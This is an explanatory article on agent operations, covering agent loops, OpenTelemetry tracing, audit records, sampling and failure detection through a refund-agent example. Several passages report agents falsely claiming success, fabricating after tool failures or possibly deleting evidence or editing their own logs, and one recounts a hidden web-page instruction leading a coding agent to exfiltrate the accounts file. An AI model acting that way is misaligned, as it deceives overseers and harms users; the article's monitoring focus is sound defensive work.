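# Agent operations (AgentOps): tracing, circuit breakers, cost ceilings and deployment governance for AI agents

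## What agent operations covers and why ordinary monitoring falls short

Agent operations (AgentOps) is the work of keeping AI agents reliable, affordable and accountable once they are in use. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching a database, editing a file or issuing a refund, and carries it out with tools. Because the model chooses the actions, nobody can know in advance everything an agent will do on a given task or how much the task will cost. The field grew out of older practices for running software, and how much of it is new is debatable.

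### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model reads and writes text as tokens, small pieces of text that providers also use as the unit for billing. Its reply contains either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If the reply requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

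A step is one pass through the loop, made up of a model call and the resulting tool calls. A run is the whole task, from the first model call to the last, including any work the agent hands to sub-agents. Vocabulary varies between vendors. Bolin uses "turn" for a whole run, while the documentation for Anthropic's agent development kit uses it for a single step, so a cap of twenty turns could mean twenty steps or twenty runs.

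In Anthropic's worked example, an agent is asked to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent first runs the tests and sees three failures. It then reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, and in its fourth step it reports that everything passes. The task takes four steps and five tool calls, in an order that no programmer specified.

Each step sends the earlier conversation again, so the prompt keeps growing. If the first prompt holds 5,000 tokens and every step adds 1,000, ten steps send 95,000 input tokens in total and twenty steps send 290,000, about three times as many. Providers reduce the extra computation by reusing earlier results, which according to Bolin makes the work of running the model grow linearly. This reuse requires the old prompt to be an exact prefix of the new one, so changing the list of tools partway through prevents it. Since an agent may make hundreds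 of tool calls before it answers, a stuck agent can become expensive without doing anything unusual in any single step.

### Where the term came from

The name AgentOps referred to a product before it referred to a discipline. Agency, a San Francisco start-up, launched AgentOps.ai in 2024 as a platform for observing and testing agents. According to its August press release, VCAonline's *Agency AI Raises $2.6M in Pre-Seed Funding to Revolutionize AI Agent Development* (2024), thousands of teams used the platform each month. The name is still used for both, and "AgentOps" in a list of software probably refers to the company's product.

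That November, in *AgentOps*, Dong, Lu and Zhu (2024) used the word as a name for the field, which they described as "a specialised DevOps paradigm tailored for agents". DevOps combines developing software with running it, so that new versions go out quickly and reliably. The three researchers, at Australia's national science agency, focused mainly on observability, the ability to work out what happened inside an agent from the recorded inputs and outputs of its parts. They searched GitHub and the web and chose 17 relevant tools, including Agency's. All of the tools they listed could trace an agent's execution, but only six of the fifteen in their feature comparison had guardrails, rules that limit what an agent may do.

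*Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025), from IBM Research, widened the idea to a six-stage pipeline: observe behaviour, collect metrics, detect issues, identify the root cause, recommend improvements and automate the fix. In the paper's example, an agent uses a new diagnostic tool inconsistently and more of its tasks start to fail. The pipeline traces the failures to an inaccurate prompt, adds clearer instructions and keeps monitoring to see whether the fix holds, all without changing the code. The last stage is ambitious because it has one automated system rewrite the instructions of another.

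A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences cut the stages to four. Its early version, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, presented itself as the first work to propose the concept systematically, which is hard to square with a taxonomy of AgentOps published nine months before. The revised version of June 2026 discusses both predecessors and makes a narrower claim, to have organised the field around diagnosing failures and recovering from them. There Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, define AgentOps as the operational techniques that maintain the reliability, safety and controllability of agent systems. The four stages are:

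- Monitoring, which collects the evidence: measurements, logs, traces (full records of runs) and checkpoints (saved states).
- Anomaly detection, which establishes that something has gone wrong. An anomaly is any event before, during or after execution that disrupts the task or keeps it from being properly completed.
- Root cause localization, which identifies the component at fault and the step at which the fault first occurred.
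- Resolution, which repairs the run, for instance by returning to a healthy checkpoint and replaying the steps after it.

This scheme centres on failure, so spending limits and human sign-off fit it less well, but practitioners include them anyway. Red Hat's *What is AgentOps?* gives sample instructions to stop a task that costs more than five dollars or takes more than twenty steps. IBM's *What is AgentOps?* calls the field "roughly-defined" and adds that there is no universally agreed way of doing it, which is still a fair description.

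### Neighbouring disciplines

Several fields with similar names overlap with this one, and what each of them looks after is the easiest way to tell them apart.

| Name | What it looks after |
|---|---|
| DevOps | The building, testing and release of software |
| Site reliability engineering | Running services, held to explicit targets such as availability |
| MLOps | Machine-learning models: their data, training, deployment and drifting accuracy |
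| LLMOps | Applications built on language models: prompts, invented answers, the cost of model calls |
| AIOps | IT systems, with machine learning as the tool |
| AgenticOps | IT systems, with agents as the tool |
| AgentOps | The agents themselves |

The term AgenticOps causes the most confusion because it differs from AgentOps by two letters but means using agents to run operations. Cisco's *What is agentic operations (AgenticOps)?* gives the example of a slow branch-office network. One agent notices the slowdown, others trace it to a misconfigured router, and another proposes a repair, which it applies once an engineer approves. If the repair agent kept proposing the same useless fix, noticing and stopping it would be AgentOps. Dong and colleagues ran into this confusion when their search for "agent" and "DevOps" returned 618 code repositories, and most of those they screened used agents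 to do DevOps. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) covers agents that run production services and uses the separate label "AgentOps-for-agents" for the upkeep of agents.

AgentOps differs from LLMOps in degree. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) uses LLMOps to mean managing applications built on language models, and AgentOps to mean managing the behaviour of a multi-step workflow while it runs, where one wrong action can spread to other tools, services and users. An agent needs both, while a chatbot that answers from a single model call hardly needs AgentOps. Red Hat treats DevOps and LLMOps as prerequisites for AgentOps.

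AgentOps most closely resembles site reliability engineering, which already uses numerical targets for a service, budgets for tolerable failure, and deliberate fault injection to test safeguards. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes AgentOps as a descendant of that field and holds that the older ideas carry over once "reliable" also covers the quality of an agent's decisions, how faithfully it completes the task, and what each operation costs.

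### The case for a separate discipline

The argument for going beyond existing monitoring tools is that agents choose their path at run time and can fail even when every call they make succeeds. Those tools check whether calls succeed, so they will miss failures that matter.

The least disputed claim is that agents choose their own path, though the degree of choice varies. Moshkovich and Zeltyn note that identical inputs often lead to different outcomes, so a tester can execute every line of code without covering every behaviour. Red Hat places systems on a scale from "do A, then B, then C" to a goal with no prescribed steps. Systems near the scripted end have few choices to make, so conventional testing is mostly sufficient for them.

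Wang and colleagues give two examples of an agent failing even though its tool calls succeed. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment and to keep the old one until a new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no new slot. The cancellation and the search both worked, so every tool call can return a success code, and a detector that checks the logs for errors may find none. In the second example, an expense agent reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks it against policy and submits it for reimbursement. All four operations complete normally, but the agent classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, and the company pays for it.

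The two cases need different kinds of checks. A simple rule that no cancellation goes out before a confirmation comes back could have saved the appointment. Someone has to think of that rule and write it, but a computer can then enforce it without understanding anything. No such rule catches the sightseeing tour. The policy check worked correctly on a false description, and exposing the error requires judging what the receipt means.

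Both cases are constructed, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents claim a task is done when the state of the system shows otherwise. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, these false claims of success made up 45 to 48 per cent of failures in settings where only the agent could act on the system. In a telecoms setting where the customer could also act, the figure was 3 per cent. Because the rate varies so much between settings, quoting a single figure for agents in general would be misleading.

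Failures can also start in the tool. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent API failure as a response from an API (the interface through which one program calls another) that looks successful but does not answer the agent's request. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6 to 26 per cent of runs affected by tool failures ended in a confident fabrication, typically because the agent accepted bad data when it first saw it. The damage may also appear late, as in an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) where an outdated memory record at step 3 shows up as a failure at step 18.

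The claim about existing tools, as usually stated, is the weakest of the three. *FailureAtlas* (2026) argues that common monitoring products define success by HTTP status, the code a web server returns to report how a request went (200 for success, 400 for a malformed request, 500 for a server fault). If an intermediary drops part of a conversation and the model makes up a fluent reply, the status is still 200 and the dashboard shows no error. This seems right about default settings, but site reliability engineers already knew that a request with status 200 can fail. The monitoring chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* counts a 200 response with the wrong content as an error, and adds that catching such cases can take quite different monitoring from catching server faults. General platforms such as Datadog are also evolving to support agents, according to Moshkovich and Zeltyn.

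Reliability engineers already knew that a call can succeed and still return a wrong result, but with agents they lack an easy way to test for it. Someone can often write down a web page's right answer beforehand, but an agent's right answer depends on what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far. Having another language model check the result is of limited help. Advani tried five models as judges, and none scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers built on word frequencies reached 0.83, though they need examples from the same kind of work.

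Budgets, circuit breakers and staged releases all predate language-model agents, and Red Hat's five-dollar limit would suit any overnight batch job. For agents, though, these mechanisms have to count different things and trigger on different conditions. A conventional circuit breaker counts failed calls, so it misses an agent that reads the same file forty times, because every read succeeds. A monthly cloud budget covers a whole account, so an agent can waste a good deal of money on one task while the account's spending looks normal. Restarting an agent also differs from restarting a crashed service, which an engineer expects to behave as it did before. The agent may take another route, and anything it cancelled or paid the first time stays cancelled or paid. In a 96-sample test by Wang and colleagues, repair at the end of a run corrected results without undoing unsafe actions.

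Agent operations is therefore less than a new science. *The CASE Framework* describes the field as rich in practices but lacking a principled account of why they work or where they will fail. It makes sense to treat each control as an existing mechanism with a new trigger, and to assess separately whether each trigger works.

### The refund agent

Wang and colleagues also describe a customer-refund system that is useful for trying out the controls, partly because its failure is easy to notice. A planner agent splits each request into a policy check, a refund and a verification. A policy agent decides whether the customer qualifies, a tool agent calls the refund API, and a verifier agent confirms the final status.

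Then the format of the policy agent's output changes. It now returns `eligible`, `reason` and `amount`, while the next step requires `eligible`, `refund_reason_code` and `refund_amount`. The agent correctly decides that the customer should get 1,299 back for a defective product, but the refund API rejects the request with status 400 because it has no reason code. The verifier agent then fails too.

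Ordinary monitoring catches the 400 error but places it at the tool agent's call, even though the tool agent only passed on what it received. An engineer who starts there may spend an afternoon debugging a component that works. Retrying doesn't help either, because the same fields will be rejected again.

Three milliseconds after the policy agent answered, the system logged a warning that the fields did not match the expected format. The refund API rejected the call about a third of a second later. The warning did not stop the request because the system only logged it. An in-path control, a check that must pass before the next call goes out, would have held the request back.

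For this one system, the main controls answer the following questions:

- Trace: what did the policy agent return, and what did the tool agent do with it?
- Root cause localization: which step went wrong first?
- Circuit breaker: after how many identical rejections do calls to the refund API stop automatically?
- Step cap and run budget: how many steps, and how much money, may a single refund use up?
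- Allowance: how much may the customer-service department spend on its agents this month?
- Permissions and approval gates: which refunds may the agent issue alone, and which wait for a person?
- Staged release: how many requests should a new version of the policy agent handle before it gets all of them?
- Kill switch: who can stop the refund agents, and how many of them at once?
- Checkpoint: from which saved state can the interrupted refund resume?
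- Agent register: who owns the policy agent, and what is it allowed to do?

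## Tracing: recording what an agent did

To find out what the policy agent returned and what the tool agent did with it, an engineer needs records made at the time of the refund. Observability depends on such records, which engineers usually divide into metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number that summarises many operations, such as tokens per hour or the share of refunds that fail. A log is a series of time-stamped messages about single events, such as the warning that the policy agent's fields did not match. A trace covers one run from start to finish and consists of spans. Each span records when one operation started and ended, the span that called it (its parent) and a set of named values called attributes.

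An audit record, which an organisation keeps as evidence of what its agents did, has stricter requirements than a debugging trace. Engineers can shorten debugging traces, delete them after a week or keep only a few, but an audit record has to include every action of the kinds it covers and stay unaltered for as long as someone may need to check it. *Towards an Agent Operating System* calls for audit ledgers that the agent cannot modify, because agents under pressure can report false successes or delete evidence. A refund should normally go ahead without a trace if the tracing server is down, but a company that needs proof of every refund should hold the refund back if the audit ledger is down, which makes the ledger an in-path control.

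### The refund run, span by span

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for metrics, logs and traces, has standard names for the things agents do. A trace of the failed refund that uses those names would look roughly like the one below. The token counts are illustrative, and real span identifiers are long random strings.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Tokens in / out | Result |
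|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_agent planner` | | error |
| 2 | 1 | `chat` (model call) | 900 / 110 | `stop` |
| 3 | 1 | `invoke_agent policy` | | no error |
| 4 | 3 | `chat` | 1,400 / 60 | `stop` |
| 5 | 1 | `invoke_agent refund-tool` | | error |
| 6 | 5 | `chat` | 700 / 50 | `tool_calls` |
| 7 | 5 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | | error 400 |
| 8 | 1 | `invoke_agent verifier` | | error |
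| 9 | 8 | `chat` | 600 / 40 | `stop` |

Span 1 starts when the request arrives, ends when the planner abandons it, and contains all the other spans. The result `stop` means the model finished its answer. The result `tool_calls` means it paused to request a tool, as in span 6, which leads to the refund call in span 7. The four model calls used a total of 3,600 input tokens and 260 output tokens. The conventions also allow token counts on the `invoke_agent` spans, so a query that sums over every span could count the same tokens two or three times.

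The trace puts the 400 error on the tool agent's call, as ordinary monitoring did. Span 3 looks healthy because the policy agent did return an answer. To see the fault, an engineer has to compare the text of that answer, including its `reason` and `amount`, to the arguments in span 7. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording the answer text and the arguments opt-in, so a correct trace of this run with default settings still points to the wrong agent.

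The best remaining clue is the logged warning, if someone can find it. A log message can carry the identifiers of its trace and span, which would link the warning to the policy agent's work. Without them, the engineer has to match timestamps across everything the system was doing at that moment. The monitoring vendor groundcover notes that log messages in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools on other servers, had no natural link to a span. The MCP maintainers (2026) deprecated that logging feature in July and recommended OpenTelemetry or plain error output instead.

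### Passing the run's identifier along

All nine spans belong together because they share a trace identifier. Inside one program, the tracing library takes care of this. When a tool runs in another process, the caller has to send the identifier along with the request, usually in a field named `traceparent`. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol gives this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

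The first two digits are the format version. The rest of the value contains the trace identifier, the calling span's identifier, and a flag for whether the caller is recording the trace. In MCP, the client writes this value into the message's `_meta` field. The server reads it and opens its own span as a child of the caller's span. OpenObserve, another monitoring vendor, points out that this method also works for a tool server on the same machine, because the value travels inside the message and not in a web header.

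Both sides have to support passing the trace identifier. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* documents how one library does this. The library had to patch private parts of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) software on the server side until a later version passed the identifier natively. A different field name also breaks the connection. In an example from the MCP documentation, a developer adds the protocol's own prefix to `traceparent`, and other software no longer recognises it.

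When the identifier gets lost, the agent and the tool server produce separate traces with nothing to connect them, as Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains. In the refund run, the engineer would still see the 400 error in span 7, but the server's record of why it rejected the request would be in a separate trace, among those of every other customer.

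Restarts cause a similar problem. AmtocSoft's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) describes an agent that stalled, resumed from a checkpoint and charged a customer $1,840 a second time. The logs contained both calls but nothing that tied the second to the original conversation. The story is unverified, but the mechanism is plausible, because a process that resumes from a checkpoint will start a new trace unless the checkpoint includes the old trace's identifier. OpenTelemetry also has a conversation identifier that could link the two traces, but tracing libraries only have to add it when one is available.

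### OpenTelemetry's conventions and their status

Two programs can send traces in the same format and still use different names for the same thing. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI settle the names. A working group started on them in April 2024 with plain model calls and later added agents, tools and MCP. These are the attributes that matter most for the controls in agent operations:

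| Attribute | What it records |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of operation, such as `chat`, `invoke_agent` or `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Which agent ran, and which version of it |
| `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | The model the program asked for, and the one that answered |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Tokens sent and received |
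| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Why the model stopped |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Which tool ran |
| `error.type` | The class of error, if the operation failed |

The model that answers can differ from the one requested, because a provider may serve a dated version of a model under a general name. The input token count should already include tokens the provider reused from its cache, so adding the cached tokens would count them twice. In Greptime's example of an agent that looks up an order, the first model call sends 1,523 tokens. The second sends 2,841, of which 1,523 come from the cache, so only 1,318 are new. Providers typically charge less for cached input, so a cost report that prices all 2,841 tokens at the full rate would usually overstate the cost of the second call.

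OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes an agent that runs inside the calling program from one on a remote service. An engineer can use this distinction to work out where to look for missing detail. If a remote agent's operator sends no spans, the trace contains one long `invoke_agent` operation and none of the steps inside it.

For MCP, the conventions define one span on the client and one on the server, both named after the method and the tool, such as `tools/call query-orders`. If a tracing library has already opened an `execute_tool` span for the same call, the MCP library should add its attributes to that span instead of creating a duplicate. The future of one of those attributes, `mcp.session.id`, is uncertain because the July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions, according to PPC Land (2026).

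None of these names is final. The official specifications for model-call and agent spans both have the status "Development". According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), published by the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and on 21 August that repository still had the same label and no official release. AmtocSoft wrongly says the conventions have been stable since late 2025, and OpenObserve wrongly says that stability varies by area. In the official tables, every attribute that begins with `gen_ai` is in Development. The tables mark `error.type` and the server's address as stable, but these belong to OpenTelemetry's general vocabulary.

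Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and OpenTelemetry advises older tracing libraries to keep sending the old format until a user opts in to the new one. A company with both older and newer libraries could build a dashboard on the new name and miss some of its agents without any error message. Adopting the conventions now is still sensible, since a team's own attribute names would eventually need translating, but the team should pin the version it uses and test that its traces follow it.

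### Prompts and outputs

A refund prompt may contain the customer's name, address, order history and complaint. Anyone who can open a trace that includes the prompt can read these details. Because such text is sensitive and bulky, OpenTelemetry recommends that tracing libraries record instructions, inputs and outputs only if a user turns this on. The default trace contains model names, token counts, durations and errors.

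A team that records the text has to choose where to keep it. It can put the text directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing environments or for storage that already meets privacy rules. Or it can keep the text in a separate store and put only a reference on the span, so that an engineer can see timings but not the customer's complaint. Greptime reports that most production teams end up using a separate store, but gives no figures.

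The privacy default makes diagnosis harder. OpenObserve notes that engineers rarely need to read the data to fix a slow database query, but they usually need the prompt and the reply to understand a bad answer. Automatic redaction helps a little. *Datadog Agent Observability natively supports OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* describes a pipeline that can remove sensitive data before it leaves the company's network. Software can recognise a card number fairly reliably, but a customer's description of an illness is much harder to detect.

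A simpler compromise for structured data is to record field names without their values. In the refund run, seeing `reason` next to `refund_reason_code` would have exposed the fault without revealing anything about the customer. This would not help with the expense agent's sightseeing tour, where the error is in the values.

Leaving out prompts doesn't make a trace anonymous, either. Tracing libraries often record web addresses, and an address may contain a customer number.

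### Where to record

An organisation can record its agents' actions in the framework (the software library that runs the agent's loop), at a gateway between the agents and the model providers, or in the operating system.

| Place | Records well | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Agents, tool calls and how they nest | What another program does once the agent has started it |
| Gateway | Models, tokens, delays and errors across many teams | Local tools, and calls that bypass the gateway |
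| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections | Agents that run on someone else's servers |

Tracing in the framework gives the most readable result, since the framework already has the names of the agents and tools. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) is a research design of this kind that records more than the usual spans. It puts a wrapper around each public method of an agent. The wrapper logs the start and runs the original method. If the method succeeds, the wrapper logs the duration and a summary of the result; if it fails, the wrapper logs the error and passes it on. A second kind of record holds prompts, replies and any reasoning text that the software can separate from the answer. A third holds interactions with outside systems, such as database queries and web requests. All three kinds share the same basic fields, including a time, a trace identifier and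 a span identifier, and the software checks every record against a fixed schema.

Fixed fields make records easier for a computer to search. To find failed refunds in a free-text log, someone has to guess how each programmer worded the message. With structured records, one query can return every failed refund call together with what the model wrote just before it. How much this helps in practice is unclear, because AlSayyad and colleagues don't report whether engineers find faults faster. They also claim minimal overhead but report no measurements of it. AgentTrace would make a poor audit record by itself. Its files are append-only, but the software that writes them runs in the agent's own process, so an agent with command-line access could presumably edit them. A failure to record also never blocks the agent, so it can act without leaving a record.

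A gateway requires less work from each team because it can meter every model call that passes through it. In the refund run, it would record the four `chat` operations and their tokens, but not the call to the refund API unless tool traffic also went through a gateway. Wang of TrueFoundry, which sells gateways, concedes that a gateway alone does not produce a complete agent trace.

Recording in the operating system doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a recorder with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight reads the agent's exchanges with the model at the point where encryption software handles them as plain text. At the same time it records which processes start, which files they open and which connections they make. To link the two, it uses three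 clues:

- the process descends from the agent's own process;
- the action follows a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds;
- a file name, web address or command from the reply reappears in the action.

A second language model then processes the combined record and checks it for suspicious activity. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page caused a coding agent to read the machine's file of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. A framework trace might have shown only a successful "execute script" call.

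Zheng and colleagues report an average overhead of under 3 per cent across three tasks, ranging from 0.4 per cent for compiling a code repository to 4.9 per cent for writing code. They ran each task three times, and the difference on a 23-second job was about one second, so some of this may be ordinary variation in how fast the model replied. The lack of a false-alarm rate is a bigger gap, since they present only three case studies. They also write that the clues "definitively establish" causes, which seems too strong for a rule based partly on timing, especially when several agents work at once.

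AgentSight also reverses OpenTelemetry's privacy default, because it has to read the prompts to work. Tracing in the framework is probably enough for refund agents that call a single API. Recording in the operating system makes more sense for coding agents, which can run any command.

### Storage and sampling

Recording full prompts takes a lot of space because the input messages attribute of each step's span repeats the whole conversation so far. In the twenty-step run from the introduction, the last prompt is 24,000 tokens long, but the twenty spans together contain 290,000, about twelve times as much. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids most of this repetition. Many monitoring systems also limit the size of an attribute, so full prompts may not fit on the spans.

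The usual way to save space is sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. The simplest method is to decide at the start of each run whether to keep its trace. Suppose a company handles 10,000 refunds a day, ten of them go wrong, and it keeps a random 1 per cent of traces. On about 90 per cent of days it will keep none of the ten. A more sophisticated rule can't do much better at that point, because so little is known about the run. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes of a model call that should be available for sampling when the span opens: the operation, provider, model and server address. None of them indicates whether the run will fail.

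The alternative is to decide after the run ends, keeping every run that had an error, took unusually many steps or cost too much. This would keep the refund trace, which contains a 400 error. However, the system has to hold all of a run's spans until the run ends, which may take hours. This method also discards failures that look like successes, such as those of the scheduling and expense agents, which produced no errors.

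A reasonable approach is to keep the small facts about every run (agent version, tokens, tool names, result) and sample only the bulky text. The sample should include some runs that look normal, since this is the only way to find failures that the sampling rules don't cover. Metrics should be calculated from all runs before sampling, because keeping a larger share of runs with errors would make the agents look worse than they are. All audit records need to be kept.

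### What a complete trace leaves unexplained

A company that records every span and all of the text can establish what the agent did at each recorded point, such as whether it called the refund API, with which arguments, and what the API returned. That settles many disputes, but it doesn't necessarily explain why the agent acted as it did.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and AgentTrace stores this text as a record of the agent's deliberation. But the text is itself model output, so even an exact copy can omit what actually determined the choice. If the expense agent wrote that the tour was part of the conference programme, a reader could check that statement against the receipt but could not tell from the trace whether the model would have chosen the same category without that statement.

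To find out whether an input affected what the agent did, someone has to change that input and run the agent again. Because agents vary from run to run, a single rerun proves little. *Towards an Agent Operating System* points out that a proper comparison needs many runs, which nobody has in production. The agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can show an engineer where to start looking, for example when it mentions a fact that appears nowhere in the prompt or the tool results.

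The delayed failure is a bigger problem for current tracing. When an outdated memory record at step 3 causes a failure at step 18, a complete trace contains both steps but doesn't connect them. Parent links record which operation called which, but information can take a different route. Even in the short refund trace, the wrong fields passed between the policy agent (span 3) and the tool agent (span 5), but the trace records both only as children of the planner, with no link between them. A person can work out the connection from nine spans, but hardly from a run with hundreds of tool calls.

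The conventions for memory and document searches have an optional attribute for the documents returned, which should include at least an identifier and a relevance score for each, but they don't call for a date. An outdated record can therefore appear in the trace with a score of 0.95 and look like an excellent result. *Towards an Agent Operating System* proposes that future traces link each output to the reasoning, tool calls and memory records behind it, and show how fresh each record was. A team can already add the date of the last update as a custom attribute, which would at least reveal that the record at step 3 was old. To show that it caused the failure at step 18, the team would still have to compare the run with others that used an up-to-date record.

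## Finding the fault in a run

A trace shows what an agent did, but somebody still has to judge whether it did its job. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides this work into three questions: whether the run failed, why it failed, and at what point the failure became inevitable. The failed refund produced a 400 error, so the failure was obvious and only the step that caused it had to be found. Every operation in the expense agent's run succeeded, so nobody has a reason to look for its wrong classification, though it is easy to find in the trace once somebody suspects it.

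### Noticing that a run failed

The simplest detector is a rule on the order of tool calls, like the one that could have saved the patient's appointment. Such a rule misses any mistake that nobody foresaw. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a fixed set of rules with a person's judgement of 27 cases. The rules raised no false alarms on the 21 sound cases but caught only three of the six bad ones.

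A final-state check inspects the records the agent was supposed to change, not the conversation. After an agent reports a refund, software can look up whether 1,299 reached the right account, which exposes refunds that were never made. This works well on simulated tasks because the designers know the correct final state, but on live traffic someone has to supply it independently of the agent. The expense agent's records match its own wrong classification, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. The check also misses damage along the way, such as when an agent pays the wrong customer and then reverses the payment.

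A second model can read the whole trace and score it, which in principle lets it catch errors in the content of a run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried a mid-sized open model as a judge on 660 simulated customer-service runs, of which 596 had failed. The judge called 99 per cent of the runs failures. Most of those verdicts were correct because nine runs in ten had failed, but they hardly separated good runs from bad ones. A fairer measure is how often a detector rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The judge scored 0.43 on this measure, while counting the steps in each run scored 0.72.

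The judge did badly partly because it read only the conversation, while success depended on the database. A conversation in which the agent gives up and politely hands the customer to a human can end much like one in which it finishes the job. The judge was one modest model with one prompt, so a stronger one may well do better, but Advani's five judges also had trouble. Giving the judge the final database records as well as the conversation seems an obvious improvement.

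The best single detector in the study measured how far the agent's activations (the numbers inside the model as it chooses a step) were from those in successful runs. It scored 0.79, but only 0.62 when no tool had returned an error. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't see its activations.

People who read sampled runs can notice problems that no rule covers, and their verdicts show how well the other detectors work. But they are slow, and runs can be long. The coding runs that annotators read for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) averaged about 120 steps. If one run in a hundred is faulty and a reviewer reads 100 random runs a day, the reviewer will see no faulty runs on 37 per cent of days.

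User complaints are easy to collect, but they arrive late and depend on someone noticing a loss. A customer whose refund never came will probably write in, but one who was refunded twice probably won't, and neither will the employee whose tour the company paid for.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs, of which 1 per cent are faulty. A detector catches 90 per cent of the faulty runs and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the good ones. It therefore flags 90 faulty runs and 495 good ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are real. The same detector gives very different results as failures become rarer:

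| Runs that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

If 1 per cent of runs are faulty, catching all of them would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 15 to 17 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent would raise that share to about 65 per cent, which is a good reason to prefer narrow rules that almost never raise false alarms.

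Naagarajan and Streif report the same problem with their own detector. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, a quarter of its alarms would be real if 5 per cent of runs failed, but only 6 per cent would be real if 1 per cent of runs failed. These figures imply that it catches a little under two thirds of failures. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review. In the example above, someone who read all 585 flagged runs would find 90 faults, compared with about six in 585 runs chosen at random. If the same detector stopped runs automatically, it would interrupt 495 good ones.

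A second check of the flagged runs helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. An independent detector with the same error rates would leave 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones. Two language models that read the same transcript probably make many of the same mistakes, so it makes more sense to follow a model's score with a check of the records.

### Finding the step that caused it

Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the step responsible for a failed run. They usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from the origin, the first step at which the state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. For example, a tool might return an outdated record at step 3, and the agent might skip a check at step 10 that would have exposed it. The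 origin is step 3, but the decisive error is the skipped check at step 10, and an engineer would fix the two in different places.

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, made fault attribution measurable. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Software assembled the agents in 126 of the runs, which are mostly short. The other 58 come from a hand-built system and have 5 to 130 steps.

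The original study tested three ways of using a language model to find the error. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the error. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the study reported step accuracies of 25.5 per cent on the first group and 8.8 per cent on the second. Identifying the agent at fault was easier. In a later comparison, a model that read the whole log named the right agent about 60 and 48 per cent of the time on the two groups.

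That comparison comes from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which also presents a more elaborate method. The method starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces backwards through the steps whose information that step used. A language model then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which the agents made no progress. The two searches yield at most four candidates, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. In the refund run, this should lead from the rejected call back to the policy agent's wrongly named fields. The method doesn't rerun anything to check the model's judgment.

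Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, instead trained a small network to rank steps by a language model's internal activations. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave the logs to newer commercial models and simply asked. The table shows how often each approach found the exact step:

| Approach | Software-assembled agents | Hand-built system |
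|---|---|---|
| One model reads the whole log (baseline) | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Tracing the error backwards | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Trained ranking of steps | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Newer models, asked directly (best of five) | 52.4% | 39.3% |

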